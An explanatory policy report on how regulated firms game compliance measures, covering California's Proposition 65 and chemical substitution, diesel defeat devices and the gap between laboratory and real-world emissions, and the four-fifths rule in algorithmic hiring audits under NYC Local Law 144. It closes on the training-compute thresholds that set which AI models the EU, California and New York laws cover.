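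Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, looked for the effect in people's bodies. They used a federal survey that collects blood and urine from about 5,000 Americans a year, and tracked 37 chemicals from 1999 to 2016. For the 11 that California listed during that period, they estimated

ln(concentration) = a + b × listed + c × California + d × (listed × California) + controls

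where "listed" is 1 once the chemical is on the list and 0 before, and "California" is 1 for people living there. The coefficient b is the change after listing among people outside California, and d is any additional change among Californians.

Concentrations of 6 of the 11 chemicals fell significantly after listing, including three phthalates (additives used in plastics) and bisphenol A (BPA), which is used in hard plastics and can linings. None of the six fell significantly more in California than elsewhere. BPA, for example, fell by about 39 percent (b = −0.5), and the difference for California was not statistically significant (d = 0.1).

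If companies reformulate for the whole country, as most of the interviewed manufacturers said they do, d would be zero even if the law caused the entire decline. It would also be zero if the law had no effect and exposure was falling everywhere for other reasons. The comparison is, however, evidence against a large effect from the warnings themselves, because companies have to give them only in California.

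Other evidence in the study supports the second explanation for some chemicals. Concentrations also fell for 11 of the 15 chemicals that California had not listed by 2016. PFOS, an industrial chemical used in stain-resistant coatings, fell by 77 percent before the state listed it. For BPA, the duty to warn applied only at the very end of the data, though some companies may have acted in anticipation. The state listed BPA in 2013, removed it after a court case and listed it again in 2015, and businesses have 12 months after a listing before they must warn. Acrylamide levels in people did not fall significantly after its 2011 listing, even though manufacturers had agreed to reduce it in potato chips and french fries.

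The best evidence that the law reduced exposure concerns DiNP, a phthalate. Its median concentration rose in every two-year survey from 2005–2006 to 2011–2012. California listed it in 2013, and the median fell by 65 percent between the 2013–2014 and 2015–2016 surveys. The timing of the reversal is hard to attribute to a general trend, but only one survey after the listing shows it, and other laws and consumer campaigns also targeted phthalates. Knox and colleagues conclude that the law very likely reduced some exposures but that national data usually cannot isolate its effect. The null results they reported deserve weight because part of their funding came from payments that parties in Proposition 65 cases made to the institute in place of civil penalties.

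### Substitution

Exposure to DiNP had been rising partly because manufacturers were using it to replace DEHP, an already listed phthalate. Similarly, exposure to DnBP fell after its listing in 2005, while the median for DiBP, a close relative the state had not listed, rose by 240 percent between 2001–2002 and 2015–2016. Median BPA fell by 15 percent between the last two surveys, while bisphenol S (BPS), a common substitute in receipt paper and plastics, rose by 20 percent.

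A company that replaces BPA with BPS reduces its measured exposure to zero, but the harm may fall by much less. The company may have acted in good faith, since an unlisted chemical can seem safe. The state later listed BPS, and plaintiffs could seek penalties over it from the end of 2024. LexBlog's *2025 California Proposition 65 Trends* (2026) reports that BPS accounted for nearly a fifth of all notices in 2025, and that the state is considering listing a whole class of bisphenols. Knox and colleagues favor listing by class, and would also require companies to replace a listed chemical with a safer one. Listing by class would prevent the easiest substitutions, but it would also cover any harmless members of the class.

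### Why a dose is hard to game

The harm from lead depends on how much enters the body, and a company that cuts the lead in its powder by 40 percent cuts its customers' intake from the powder by the same share. A debt-to-income ratio, by contrast, can fall through paperwork alone. Plaintiffs can also measure the lead without the manufacturer's cooperation by buying the product in a shop and having any competent laboratory test it, and the prospect of a settlement gives them a financial reason to do so. In terms of the earlier model, altering the measurement is expensive and detection is likely, so reducing the chemical is often the cheapest way to meet the safe harbor level.

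The advantage applies only to chemicals that have a safe harbor level. A test for lead will not detect a harmful substitute, and a product can stay under the level for each of several chemicals without anyone examining their combined effect. A laboratory also cannot measure how much powder people eat, so the manufacturer can argue for a lower figure.

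## Vehicle emissions: passing the laboratory test

Emissions limits for cars are mandatory, not safe harbors. A new diesel car in the European Union may emit no more than 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides (NOx) per kilometer, and a manufacturer cannot defend a higher figure as reasonable. But for decades manufacturers had to prove compliance only in a fixed laboratory test, and regulators rarely checked emissions outside it. Passing the test therefore worked much like a safe harbor, regardless of what the car emitted on the road.

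The EU's procedure is called type approval. Before selling a new model, the manufacturer submits a prototype to a national authority, whose approval is valid across the EU. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s response to the “dieselgate” scandal* (2019), accredited testing firms carry out the tests, sometimes on the manufacturer's own premises.

The European Parliament later held an inquiry into how authorities had used this system. *Hearing of Mr Alexander Dobrindt* (2016), a paper by the Parliament's Greens/EFA group, reports that testing firms and approval authorities told the inquiry they considered themselves responsible only for applying the laboratory test, not for enforcing the rule that cars must meet the limits "in normal use". The inquiry concluded that the European Commission and national governments had known for more than a decade that diesel cars' NOx emissions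 differed greatly between the laboratory and the road. Yet no national authority had searched for software designed to cheat the test, as EUbusiness' *Clean up act on car emissions, MEPs tell EU* reports.

### From tuning to cheating

The old test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), was a fixed sequence of speeds that a car followed on rollers. It covered 11 kilometers in just under 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration and long stops. Every manufacturer knew the sequence in advance and could optimize its cars for it in ways that ranged from ordinary engineering to fraud.

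Manufacturers could lawfully tune a car to the test cycle, for example with a system that switches the engine off whenever the car stops. The car stood still for about 280 seconds of the 11-kilometer test. If a gasoline engine burns 0.8 liters an hour when idling, the system could save up to 0.06 liters over the test, or 13 grams of carbon dioxide (CO2) per kilometer. On a 30-kilometer commute with five minutes of standing, it would save only 5 grams per kilometer. The saving is real, but the test overstates it, so a manufacturer has reason to choose this system over one that saves more on the road.

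Manufacturers could also exploit the test's tolerances. For example, the laboratory could be anywhere from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius, so they could test at the warm end of the range, where an engine uses less fuel. The measured CO2 could also be up to 4 percent above the official figure, so a car that measured 130 grams per kilometer could have an official figure of 125. This was legal, but it was still gaming, because it lowered the official figure without reducing the car's emissions.

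EU law prohibits defeat devices, which it defines as design elements that sense conditions such as temperature or speed in order to change how the emission controls work, and that make those controls less effective in conditions to be expected in normal use. The European Commission notes exceptions for protecting the engine from severe damage and for safety. Lawyers have argued over these exceptions, and over the words "in order to", for a decade.

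### Carbon dioxide in the laboratory and on the road

In 2009 the EU set mandatory CO2 standards for the average emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. The target was 130 grams per kilometer for 2015 and 95 for 2020–21, adjusted for the weight of the cars. Because only laboratory results counted toward the target, manufacturers now had a strong reason to lower them.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, has long compared official figures with the fuel consumption that drivers report. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, put the average gap at 4 percent for cars registered in 2001 and about 37 percent for those registered in 2016. An earlier ICCT estimate, which the European Court of Auditors cites, shows a similar trend. Between 2001 and 2016, the official average fell by 52 grams of CO2 per kilometer,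 from 170 to 118, while the estimated average on the road fell by only 17, from 182 to 165.

Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, found almost the same proportion using other data. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they estimate that about 65 percent of the fuel economy gains since the policy began were false. At a social cost of $40 per ton of carbon, the missing reductions were worth $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014. They attribute the growing gap to gaming because it appeared in cars made after the policy began.

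Reynaert and Sallee found that car buyers gained overall from gaming. Suppose a manufacturer has to lower a model's official figure by 10 grams. Better technology would cost $1,000 per car and save the buyer $700 in fuel, while gaming the test would cost $100 per car. If the manufacturer passes its costs on in the price, the gamed car costs $900 less to buy than the improved one and $700 more to fuel, so the buyer is $200 better off. A buyer who believes the official figure may choose the wrong car, but in most of their simulations the lower price outweighed such mistakes.

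The losses fall on people outside the sale. Everyone bears the extra climate damage, and governments that tax cars by their official CO2 figures lose revenue. In California, plaintiffs test products for a share of a settlement, but regulators cannot rely on car buyers to police gaming if the buyers benefit from it.

### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

NOx emissions showed a similar gap. The European Commission's own research center warned in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory, but the warning led to no action against any manufacturer.

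The evidence against Volkswagen came from the United States, where NOx limits were stricter. The ICCT commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, so the technology to comply evidently existed. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and admitted the truth only after regulators refused to approve its models for the coming year.

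In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused Volkswagen, citing emissions of up to 40 times the limit. The company then admitted that it had fitted defeat devices in 11 million vehicles worldwide. These devices were software that turned the emission controls fully on when it detected a laboratory test and reduced them in normal driving.

Volkswagen has since paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, mostly in the United States, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*. That is about €2,900 for each car. Suppose that compliance would have cost €500 per car. Cheating would still have been cheaper on average whenever the chance of being caught was below about 17 percent. The near absence of checks mattered more than the size of the penalty, because a company that saw no regulator testing cars on the road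 could easily have thought the chance was lower than that.

### What counts as a defeat device in 2026

The Volkswagen software was an easy case because it responded to the test itself. In many other diesel cars, the emission controls work less well in cold weather or at high engine loads, conditions the laboratory test did not include. Courts disagree on whether this is illegal.

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software that reduced emission controls outside a range of 15 to 33 degrees Celsius was a defeat device, since much of Europe is often colder than that. Germany's highest civil court held in 2023 that owners of cars with such devices can recover 5 to 15 percent of the purchase price even if the manufacturer was only negligent.

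English law has taken a narrower view. On July 10, 2026, a judge in London ruled on sample diesel cars made by Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan between 2012 and 2017, in litigation with about 1.6 million claimants. Both sides accepted that the cars did not have to meet the numerical limits outside the test. According to the summary in the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a device is a defeat device only if it senses the test and is intended to make the emission controls work better during it, so proof that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough.

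Under that definition, most of the allegations failed. The court found against only one temperature device in Mercedes cars, which the company had removed in a December 2015 update, and a fuel injection strategy in some Peugeot-Citroën cars. Under a broader definition, it would have found defeat devices in cars from all the lead manufacturers. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants, says that the judge declined to follow several decisions of the EU court and that the law in Britain now differs from the law in much of Europe.

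Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) reports that Mercedes and Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot-Citroën, were considering appeals over the allegations on which they lost. The court scheduled a trial on damages for October 2026. Mercedes has argued that it owes drivers nothing because they suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

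The case also shows how hard it is to prove afterwards that a product behaved differently under test. The trial ran from October to December 2025, with closing arguments in March. The judge found that desktop analysis of a car's software would usually not be enough without test data, that the tests were hard to interpret, and that no method of isolating one setting's effect on NOx was entirely satisfactory. A rule that requires low emissions on the road avoids most of these difficulties, because nobody has to prove why the emissions are high.

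### Testing cars on the road

The EU has moved toward such a rule. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test, in which a car carries portable measuring equipment through city, country and highway traffic for about 90 to 120 minutes. Traffic, weather and route vary between drives, so software cannot recognize the test by a fixed sequence of speeds.

The limit for the road test is the laboratory limit multiplied by a "conformity factor", partly because portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory. The first proposal was a factor of 1.6, which would have allowed 128 milligrams per kilometer instead of 80. The EU initially set the factor at 2.1, which allowed 168 milligrams, then lowered it to 1.43 for new models from 2020 and later to 1.1, which allows 88 milligrams. A generous factor weakens the limit by a publicly known amount, while nobody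 had to state how much the old test weakened it.

The European Court of Auditors concluded that by early 2019 the road test had significantly reduced NOx emissions from new diesel cars, though it thought the stricter limit would have reduced them more. Manufacturers had also recalled more than 10 million older cars, but limited data suggested that the recalls had made little difference to emissions.

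The auditors also warned that manufacturers might optimize for the road test, which is valid only within set boundaries, including a temperature range and limits on how aggressively the driver accelerates. Emissions outside those boundaries could stay high, so the auditors suggested testing cars already in use under conditions beyond them. National authorities must now test some cars in use, and the Commission can run its own tests and impose penalties. Independent groups may also test cars, although the cost is likely to limit how many do.

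American regulators went further in making tests unpredictable. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all manufacturers that it might test their cars with driving patterns and conditions that it had not disclosed. Undisclosed conditions make it harder to tune a car to the test, since the cheapest way to pass is to make the emission controls work in most conditions. But they also reduce the certainty that a published number gives manufacturers. Regulators can preserve some of that certainty by publishing the limit and the permitted range of conditions but not the particular test.

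### Measuring fuel use in every car

For CO2, the EU replaced the old cycle with a longer and more demanding laboratory test, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), between 2017 and 2020. It also required new cars from 2021 to carry a meter that records their fuel use and distance travelled. Manufacturers collect the data wirelessly or during servicing and send them to the Commission. They still measure their own products, as banks measure their own trading risk, but the authorities check the meters' accuracy during type approval.

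Díaz and colleagues analyzed the meter data for about 7.8 million cars registered from 2021 to 2023 and compared them with the official figures.

| Year of registration | Cars with engines, except plug-in hybrids: real CO2 above official | Plug-in hybrids: real CO2 above official |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

For ordinary cars, the new test is clearly better. Drivers' own reports showed a gap of 37 percent in 2016 and show only 11 to 12 percent for recent cars, so on a like-for-like comparison the new test removed about two thirds of the gap. The recent figure from drivers' reports is lower than the one from the meters, probably in part because the reports leave out company cars. In both sets of data, the gap has been slowly growing again.

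A more accurate test did not by itself make engines cleaner. Official emissions of new cars fell by 28 percent between 2018 and 2023, but estimated emissions on the road fell by only 15 percent. Nearly all of the reduction on the road came from the growing number of battery electric cars, which have no exhaust and so emit nothing either in the laboratory or on the road. Among cars with an engine, including plug-in hybrids, official emissions fell by 16 percent and estimated emissions on the road by 1 percent.

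### Plug-in hybrids and an assumed number

A plug-in hybrid can run on a battery charged from the grid or on its engine, so its official CO2 figure depends on an assumption about how often it does each. Regulators call the assumed share of electric driving the utility factor. With this share written as U, the official figure is

U × E + (1 − U) × C

where E is the car's emissions while it runs on the charged battery and C is its emissions once the battery is empty. Suppose E is zero, C is 160 grams per kilometer and U is 85 percent. The official figure is 24 grams. If owners actually drive only a quarter of the distance on electricity, the real figure is 120 grams, five times as much. Nobody has altered a measurement or tuned the engine to the test. The laboratory can measure E and C correctly and still produce a false result, because U describes the owner's behavior and not the car.

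The gap between plug-in hybrids' emissions on the road and in the official test is still widening. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, based on official data for cars registered in 2024, gives averages of 145 grams per kilometer on the road and 24 in the test. The Commission says a chief reason is that owners charge their cars less than the formula assumes. In *Still smoking*, Transport & Environment, which campaigns for cleaner transport, puts more emphasis on design. It says manufacturers are selling heavier and more powerful models whose electric motors are too weak for them. Under either explanation, a plug-in hybrid helps its manufacturer meet the fleet target far more than it helps the climate.

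The EU already lowered the assumed electric share once, in 2025. According to Transport & Environment, a longer electric range offset about three quarters of the resulting rise in the official figure for models that manufacturers then upgraded. These upgrades physically changed the cars, but their effect on real emissions is uncertain because the formula assumes more electric driving for cars with a longer range, whether or not their owners plug them in.

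A further correction was due on November 29, 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometers, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). The Commission has better data than ever on the gap between official and actual emissions, but its proposal would delay using them for these cars by another three years. It argues that the delay gives manufacturers time to invest and encourages longer electric ranges. Germany's car industry association welcomed the proposal, while Transport & Environment had urged the Commission to keep the update. National governments and the European Parliament can still object.

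The meters could also support a more general correction. EU law requires the Commission to assess, by the end of 2026, a mechanism that from 2030 would adjust each manufacturer's CO2 performance for growth in the gap between real and official emissions. Díaz and colleagues favor lowering a manufacturer's target in proportion. If the target is 90 grams per kilometer and the gap grows from 18 to 21 percent, the target would fall to about 88 grams. The manufacturer would then gain nothing from reducing official emissions without reducing real ones. However, the mechanism would only stop the gap from growing, so a manufacturer could keep any advantage it had in the starting year.

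## Hiring: the four-fifths rule and automated screening tools

American employers and hiring software vendors often treat a ratio of 0.8 as a safe harbor against discrimination claims, although no statute makes it one. The protection came from how regulators used the number, as with the laboratory test for cars.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Treating people differently because of their group is "disparate treatment". "Disparate impact" occurs when a requirement that looks neutral excludes one group more than another without a good business reason. For example, a warehouse that requires every applicant to lift 40 kilograms will reject a larger share of women than men, even though the requirement is the same for both.

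*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes how a disparate impact case proceeds. The applicants have to show that a hiring requirement produces a significant gap in selection rates. The employer can then defend the requirement as valid and necessary. For example, an employer that requires warehouse applicants to lift heavy loads could prove that its warehouse staff do so every day. The applicants can still win if another method would have served the employer about as well with a smaller gap.

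### A rule of thumb for enforcers

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. These include the four-fifths rule, now in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies will generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio of the two rates is 0.8, which just meets the rule. If it selected 39 women, the ratio would be 0.78, which is below the threshold.

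The regulation, which Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) reproduce in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, adds that the agencies will generally not regard a ratio above four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. This falls short of a safe harbor, because "generally" leaves room for exceptions and the sentence describes only what federal agencies will do. The EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A rejected applicant can still sue an employer whose ratio is 0.85. A ratio of 0.75 does not settle the case either, since the employer can still justify its test.

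Employers had a practical reason to treat the four-fifths rule as more than a rule of thumb. The guidelines require them to validate a selection test, usually by showing that it predicts job performance, only if the test has an adverse impact. If a validation study costs $150,000 and dropping a few questions to bring the ratio of selection rates up to 0.8 costs $5,000, most employers will drop the questions.

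### Small and large applicant pools

Suppose 15 men and 10 women apply for five jobs.

| People hired | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Ratio | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 men, 1 woman | 26.7% | 10% | 0.38 | Adverse impact on women |
| 3 men, 2 women | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | No adverse impact |
| 2 men, 3 women | 13.3% | 30% | 0.44 | Adverse impact on men |

Three men and two women is the only combination that passes, so changing a single hire can reverse the result. An employer that chose the five at random would fail 61 percent of the time.

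In a large pool, the rule can miss a gap that is almost certainly not due to chance. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply, and a screening tool advances 1,000 men (20 percent) and 850 women (17 percent). The ratio is 0.85, which passes. The usual test of statistical significance divides the gap by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, p is the overall rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. The result is about 3.9. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap this large would arise about once in 9,000 trials. If women had been selected at the men's rate, another 150 would have advanced.

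Under the guidelines, a difference in selection rates that passes the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and one that fails the rule may not count if it is based on a small number of people. Applying these exceptions takes more judgment than comparing a ratio with 0.8.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio doesn't measure whether a test is relevant to the job. With enough applicants, random selection would almost always pass. A test can also predict performance well for one group and badly for another, which psychologists call differential validity. If a tool selects the best 50 of 100 men and a random 50 of 100 women, the ratio is a perfect 1.0, but the tool rejects many of the best women in favor of weaker ones. Raghavan and colleagues point out that the legal emphasis on adverse impact gives software companies little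 reason to check for differential validity.

The rule also compares selection rates by race and by sex separately, which can hide a disadvantage for people of a particular race and sex.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Selection rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 45% |
| Black | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40% |
| Selection rate for both | 45% | 40% | |

The employer passes the four-fifths rule for both race and sex, with a selection-rate ratio of 0.89 for each. But Black women advance at 0.6 times the rate of white women.

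Finally, the ratio depends on who applies. An employer whose advertisements reach few women might hire 20 of 100 male applicants and 4 of 20 female applicants, which gives a ratio of 1.0. If it then recruits more widely, attracts 30 more women and hires 3 of them, it has hired 7 of 50 women, or 14 percent, compared with 20 percent of men. The ratio falls to 0.7 even though the employer has hired more women. Under the guidelines, agencies may also discount a low ratio that results from special recruiting, and may act on a high one if the employer discouraged some groups from applying.

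### Adjusting models to clear 0.8

Automated screening makes the ratio of selection rates much easier to control. An employer with a paper test can drop a question but must wait for the next round of applicants to see the effect, while a software company can try many versions of a model on stored data in an afternoon.

In April 2019 Raghavan and colleagues searched the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic assessments, including questionnaires, games and video interviews. Fifteen mentioned bias, at least in general terms. Seven discussed legal compliance or adverse impact, and three of these (HireVue, PredictiveHire and pymetrics) named the four-fifths rule. Every company that made a concrete claim about removing bias defined bias in terms of equal outcomes and the four-fifths rule. The researchers found validation studies or claims of validation for only 5 of the 18. They had no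 access to the models, so the study covers only what the companies advertised, and some may have done more in private.

Several of the companies said they build a model, test it for adverse impact, change the model or its data if they find any, and test it again. HireVue and pymetrics said they removed or gave less weight to features closely correlated with a protected trait. Suppose a game-based test advances 50 percent of men and 36 percent of women, a ratio of 0.72, partly because it rewards fast reactions. If removing reaction time raises the women's rate to 42 percent, the ratio becomes 0.84.

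Whether removing a feature is real compliance depends on the job. If reaction time is irrelevant to selling insurance, removing it ends an unjustified barrier. For a job that needs fast reactions, removing it makes the test worse at finding good candidates of either sex. The ratio rises by the same amount in both cases. HireVue and pymetrics said that the procedure often reduced accuracy only slightly, which is plausible when a model has thousands of features. But the companies ran these tests before real applicants used the product, and a model that reaches a ratio of 0.84 among recent graduates in Michigan may not do so among warehouse applicants in New York.

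A more direct method is to rank each group separately and take the top tenth of each. This equalizes selection rates and keeps the best candidates in each group, so in theory it loses less information than deleting features. The US Employment Service once reported General Aptitude Test Battery scores this way, as percentiles among Black, Hispanic or other applicants. A National Academy of Sciences study supported this because without it the test would wrongly reject more minority applicants. The Justice Department challenged the practice in 1986 as disparate treatment, and Congress banned it in 1991.

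Software companies try to stay within that ban by using race and sex when they build a model but not when they score an applicant. Critics can object that choosing a model for its effect on racial groups is still a decision based on race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better. The city needed strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The decision also allows employers to consider how to design a test to be fair to everyone before they give it, which favors companies that adjust a model before using it. Raghavan and colleagues knew of no court challenge to the technique when they wrote.

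Not adjusting also carries a legal risk. If a company can easily find an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, a plaintiff can point to that model as the alternative the employer should have used.

### New York City's audits

New York City requires disclosure but sets no threshold. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited them within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

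*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) sets out what an audit must contain. For each group, the auditor reports the share of candidates the tool selected or, if the tool scores candidates, the share who scored above the median. The auditor then divides each group's share by the highest group's share to get an "impact ratio". The groups include combinations of race and sex, so an audit would reveal the disadvantage of the Black women in the example above. The audit must also give the number of people whose race or sex is unknown.

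The law sets no minimum ratio, so it contains no safe harbor. An employer may post a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without violating the city's law. But federal law still applies, and the posted ratio would be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer.

The median is a poor test for tools that employers use to pick a few top candidates. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in their paper *Local Law 144* that it cannot reliably detect bias because it does not capture differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose men's and women's scores are each normally distributed, with women's average a fifth of a standard deviation lower. Then 54 percent of men and 46 percent of women score above the median, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, the ratio of interview rates is about 0.7.

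Some employers meet the law's requirements with data that provide little information about their own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports up to November 2024. Employers may pool their data with that of others who use the same tool, so an audit may include few or none of an employer's own applicants. If there is not enough real data, the auditor may use test data. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, so it was a formality that gave no information about how the tool treats real people.

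In 83 percent of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Suppose a tool selects half of the men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. If all 20 were rejected women, the women's rate would be 45 out of 120, or 37.5 percent, and the ratio would be 0.75. Using this extreme assumption for each group in turn, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 percent of the ratios could really be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28 percent.

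### Evasion or narrow coverage?

Few employers have posted audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

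The other 95 percent did not necessarily break the law, because a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law does not cover a tool whose score counts equally with a recruiter's rating, but it does cover one whose score counts for 34 percent alongside two human ratings at 33 percent each, even though that tool has less influence. Wright and colleagues call a missing audit "null compliance" because outsiders can't see these weights and so can't tell whether the employer has violated the law.

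The employers' answers suggest that the law's coverage is narrow. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that some employers gave up the tools. Giving up the tools does not necessarily reduce discrimination, since the human screeners who take over may be more biased and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

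In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. In their experience, many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Yet only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits were below 0.8. One employer took down an audit with low ratios before the study began. Employers have good reason to withhold bad results, because the city's fines for a single continuing violation come to at most $547,500 a year, while a federal discrimination suit can cost far more.

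The later collection looks less favorable to the tools because 53 percent of its audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference arises because this figure counts audits rather than individual ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 each. If low ratios were scattered at random among them, about half the reports would contain at least one. So employers publish some unfavorable figures, and without the auditors' testimony, the small share of low ratios is weak evidence that employers conceal others.

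The state comptroller's review of December 2025 is better evidence about enforcement than about employers that posted no audit. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection agency had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75 percent never reached the agency. But all 32 companies had published audits, so these violations do not show how many other employers should have published one.

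The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells the bias audits that the law requires and so benefits from stricter enforcement. The agency fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a way to find violations without complaints. Applicants cannot know whether a tool is covered, so an agency that relies on their complaints would see little non-compliance even if it were common.

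Narrow coverage could explain most of the missing audits, and the auditors' accounts are good evidence that evasion explains some. The two are hard to separate because an employer can avoid the law by changing the weight it gives a score, or just by describing that weight differently. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer uses it, which would make a missing audit much easier to interpret. They also suggest setting a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one, because employers now have more reason to hide a low ratio than to raise it.

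### The federal position since 2025

While New York was requiring employers to publish impact ratios, the federal government was abandoning the rule used to interpret them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The EEOC's enforcement plan now emphasizes disparate treatment, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action*.

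On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional. The Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. The software companies' advertised practice of adjusting models until they clear 0.8 gives some support to this argument about how employers respond to a number. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, under the opinion officials would presume that a selection test is job-related, and an employer would be liable only for an arbitrary practice with no plausible connection to the job.

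Former agency leaders reject this reasoning. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has long applied the two parts of Title VII together, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined.

The federal personnel office removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules on July 31. The EEOC's plan to rescind them had reached the White House for review by October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In December the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop collecting employers' reports on the race and sex of their workers, as Hsu (2026) describes in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*. Local Law 144 takes its categories from one of those reports, so the city may need to write its own list.

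Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal disparate impact, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) reminds employers that workers can still sue. An employer with a ratio of 0.7 is now less likely to face federal enforcement but may still lose to a private plaintiff. An employer that adjusts its model to reach 0.8 may face a disparate treatment claim. It might have defended itself by citing good-faith reliance on separate 1979 guidelines, which allowed some race- and sex-conscious measures to correct an adverse impact. The EEOC withdrew those guidelines in 2026, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer use that defense.

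## Training computation as the line for regulating AI models

New York City's hiring law leaves employers to judge whether it covers them, and most of those that responded to researchers said it did not. Laws on general-purpose AI models, the versatile systems behind products such as chatbots, must also define which developers they cover. The main ones do this by the amount of computation used to train a model. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion) in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York State.

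These numbers are thresholds for which models a law covers, so a developer that stays below one avoids the law's duties without having to show that its model is safe. The threshold therefore works like a safe harbor, though other law, such as ordinary negligence, still applies.

### Who the laws cover

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of obligations for general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model is at least as capable as the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk". The provider must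 also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

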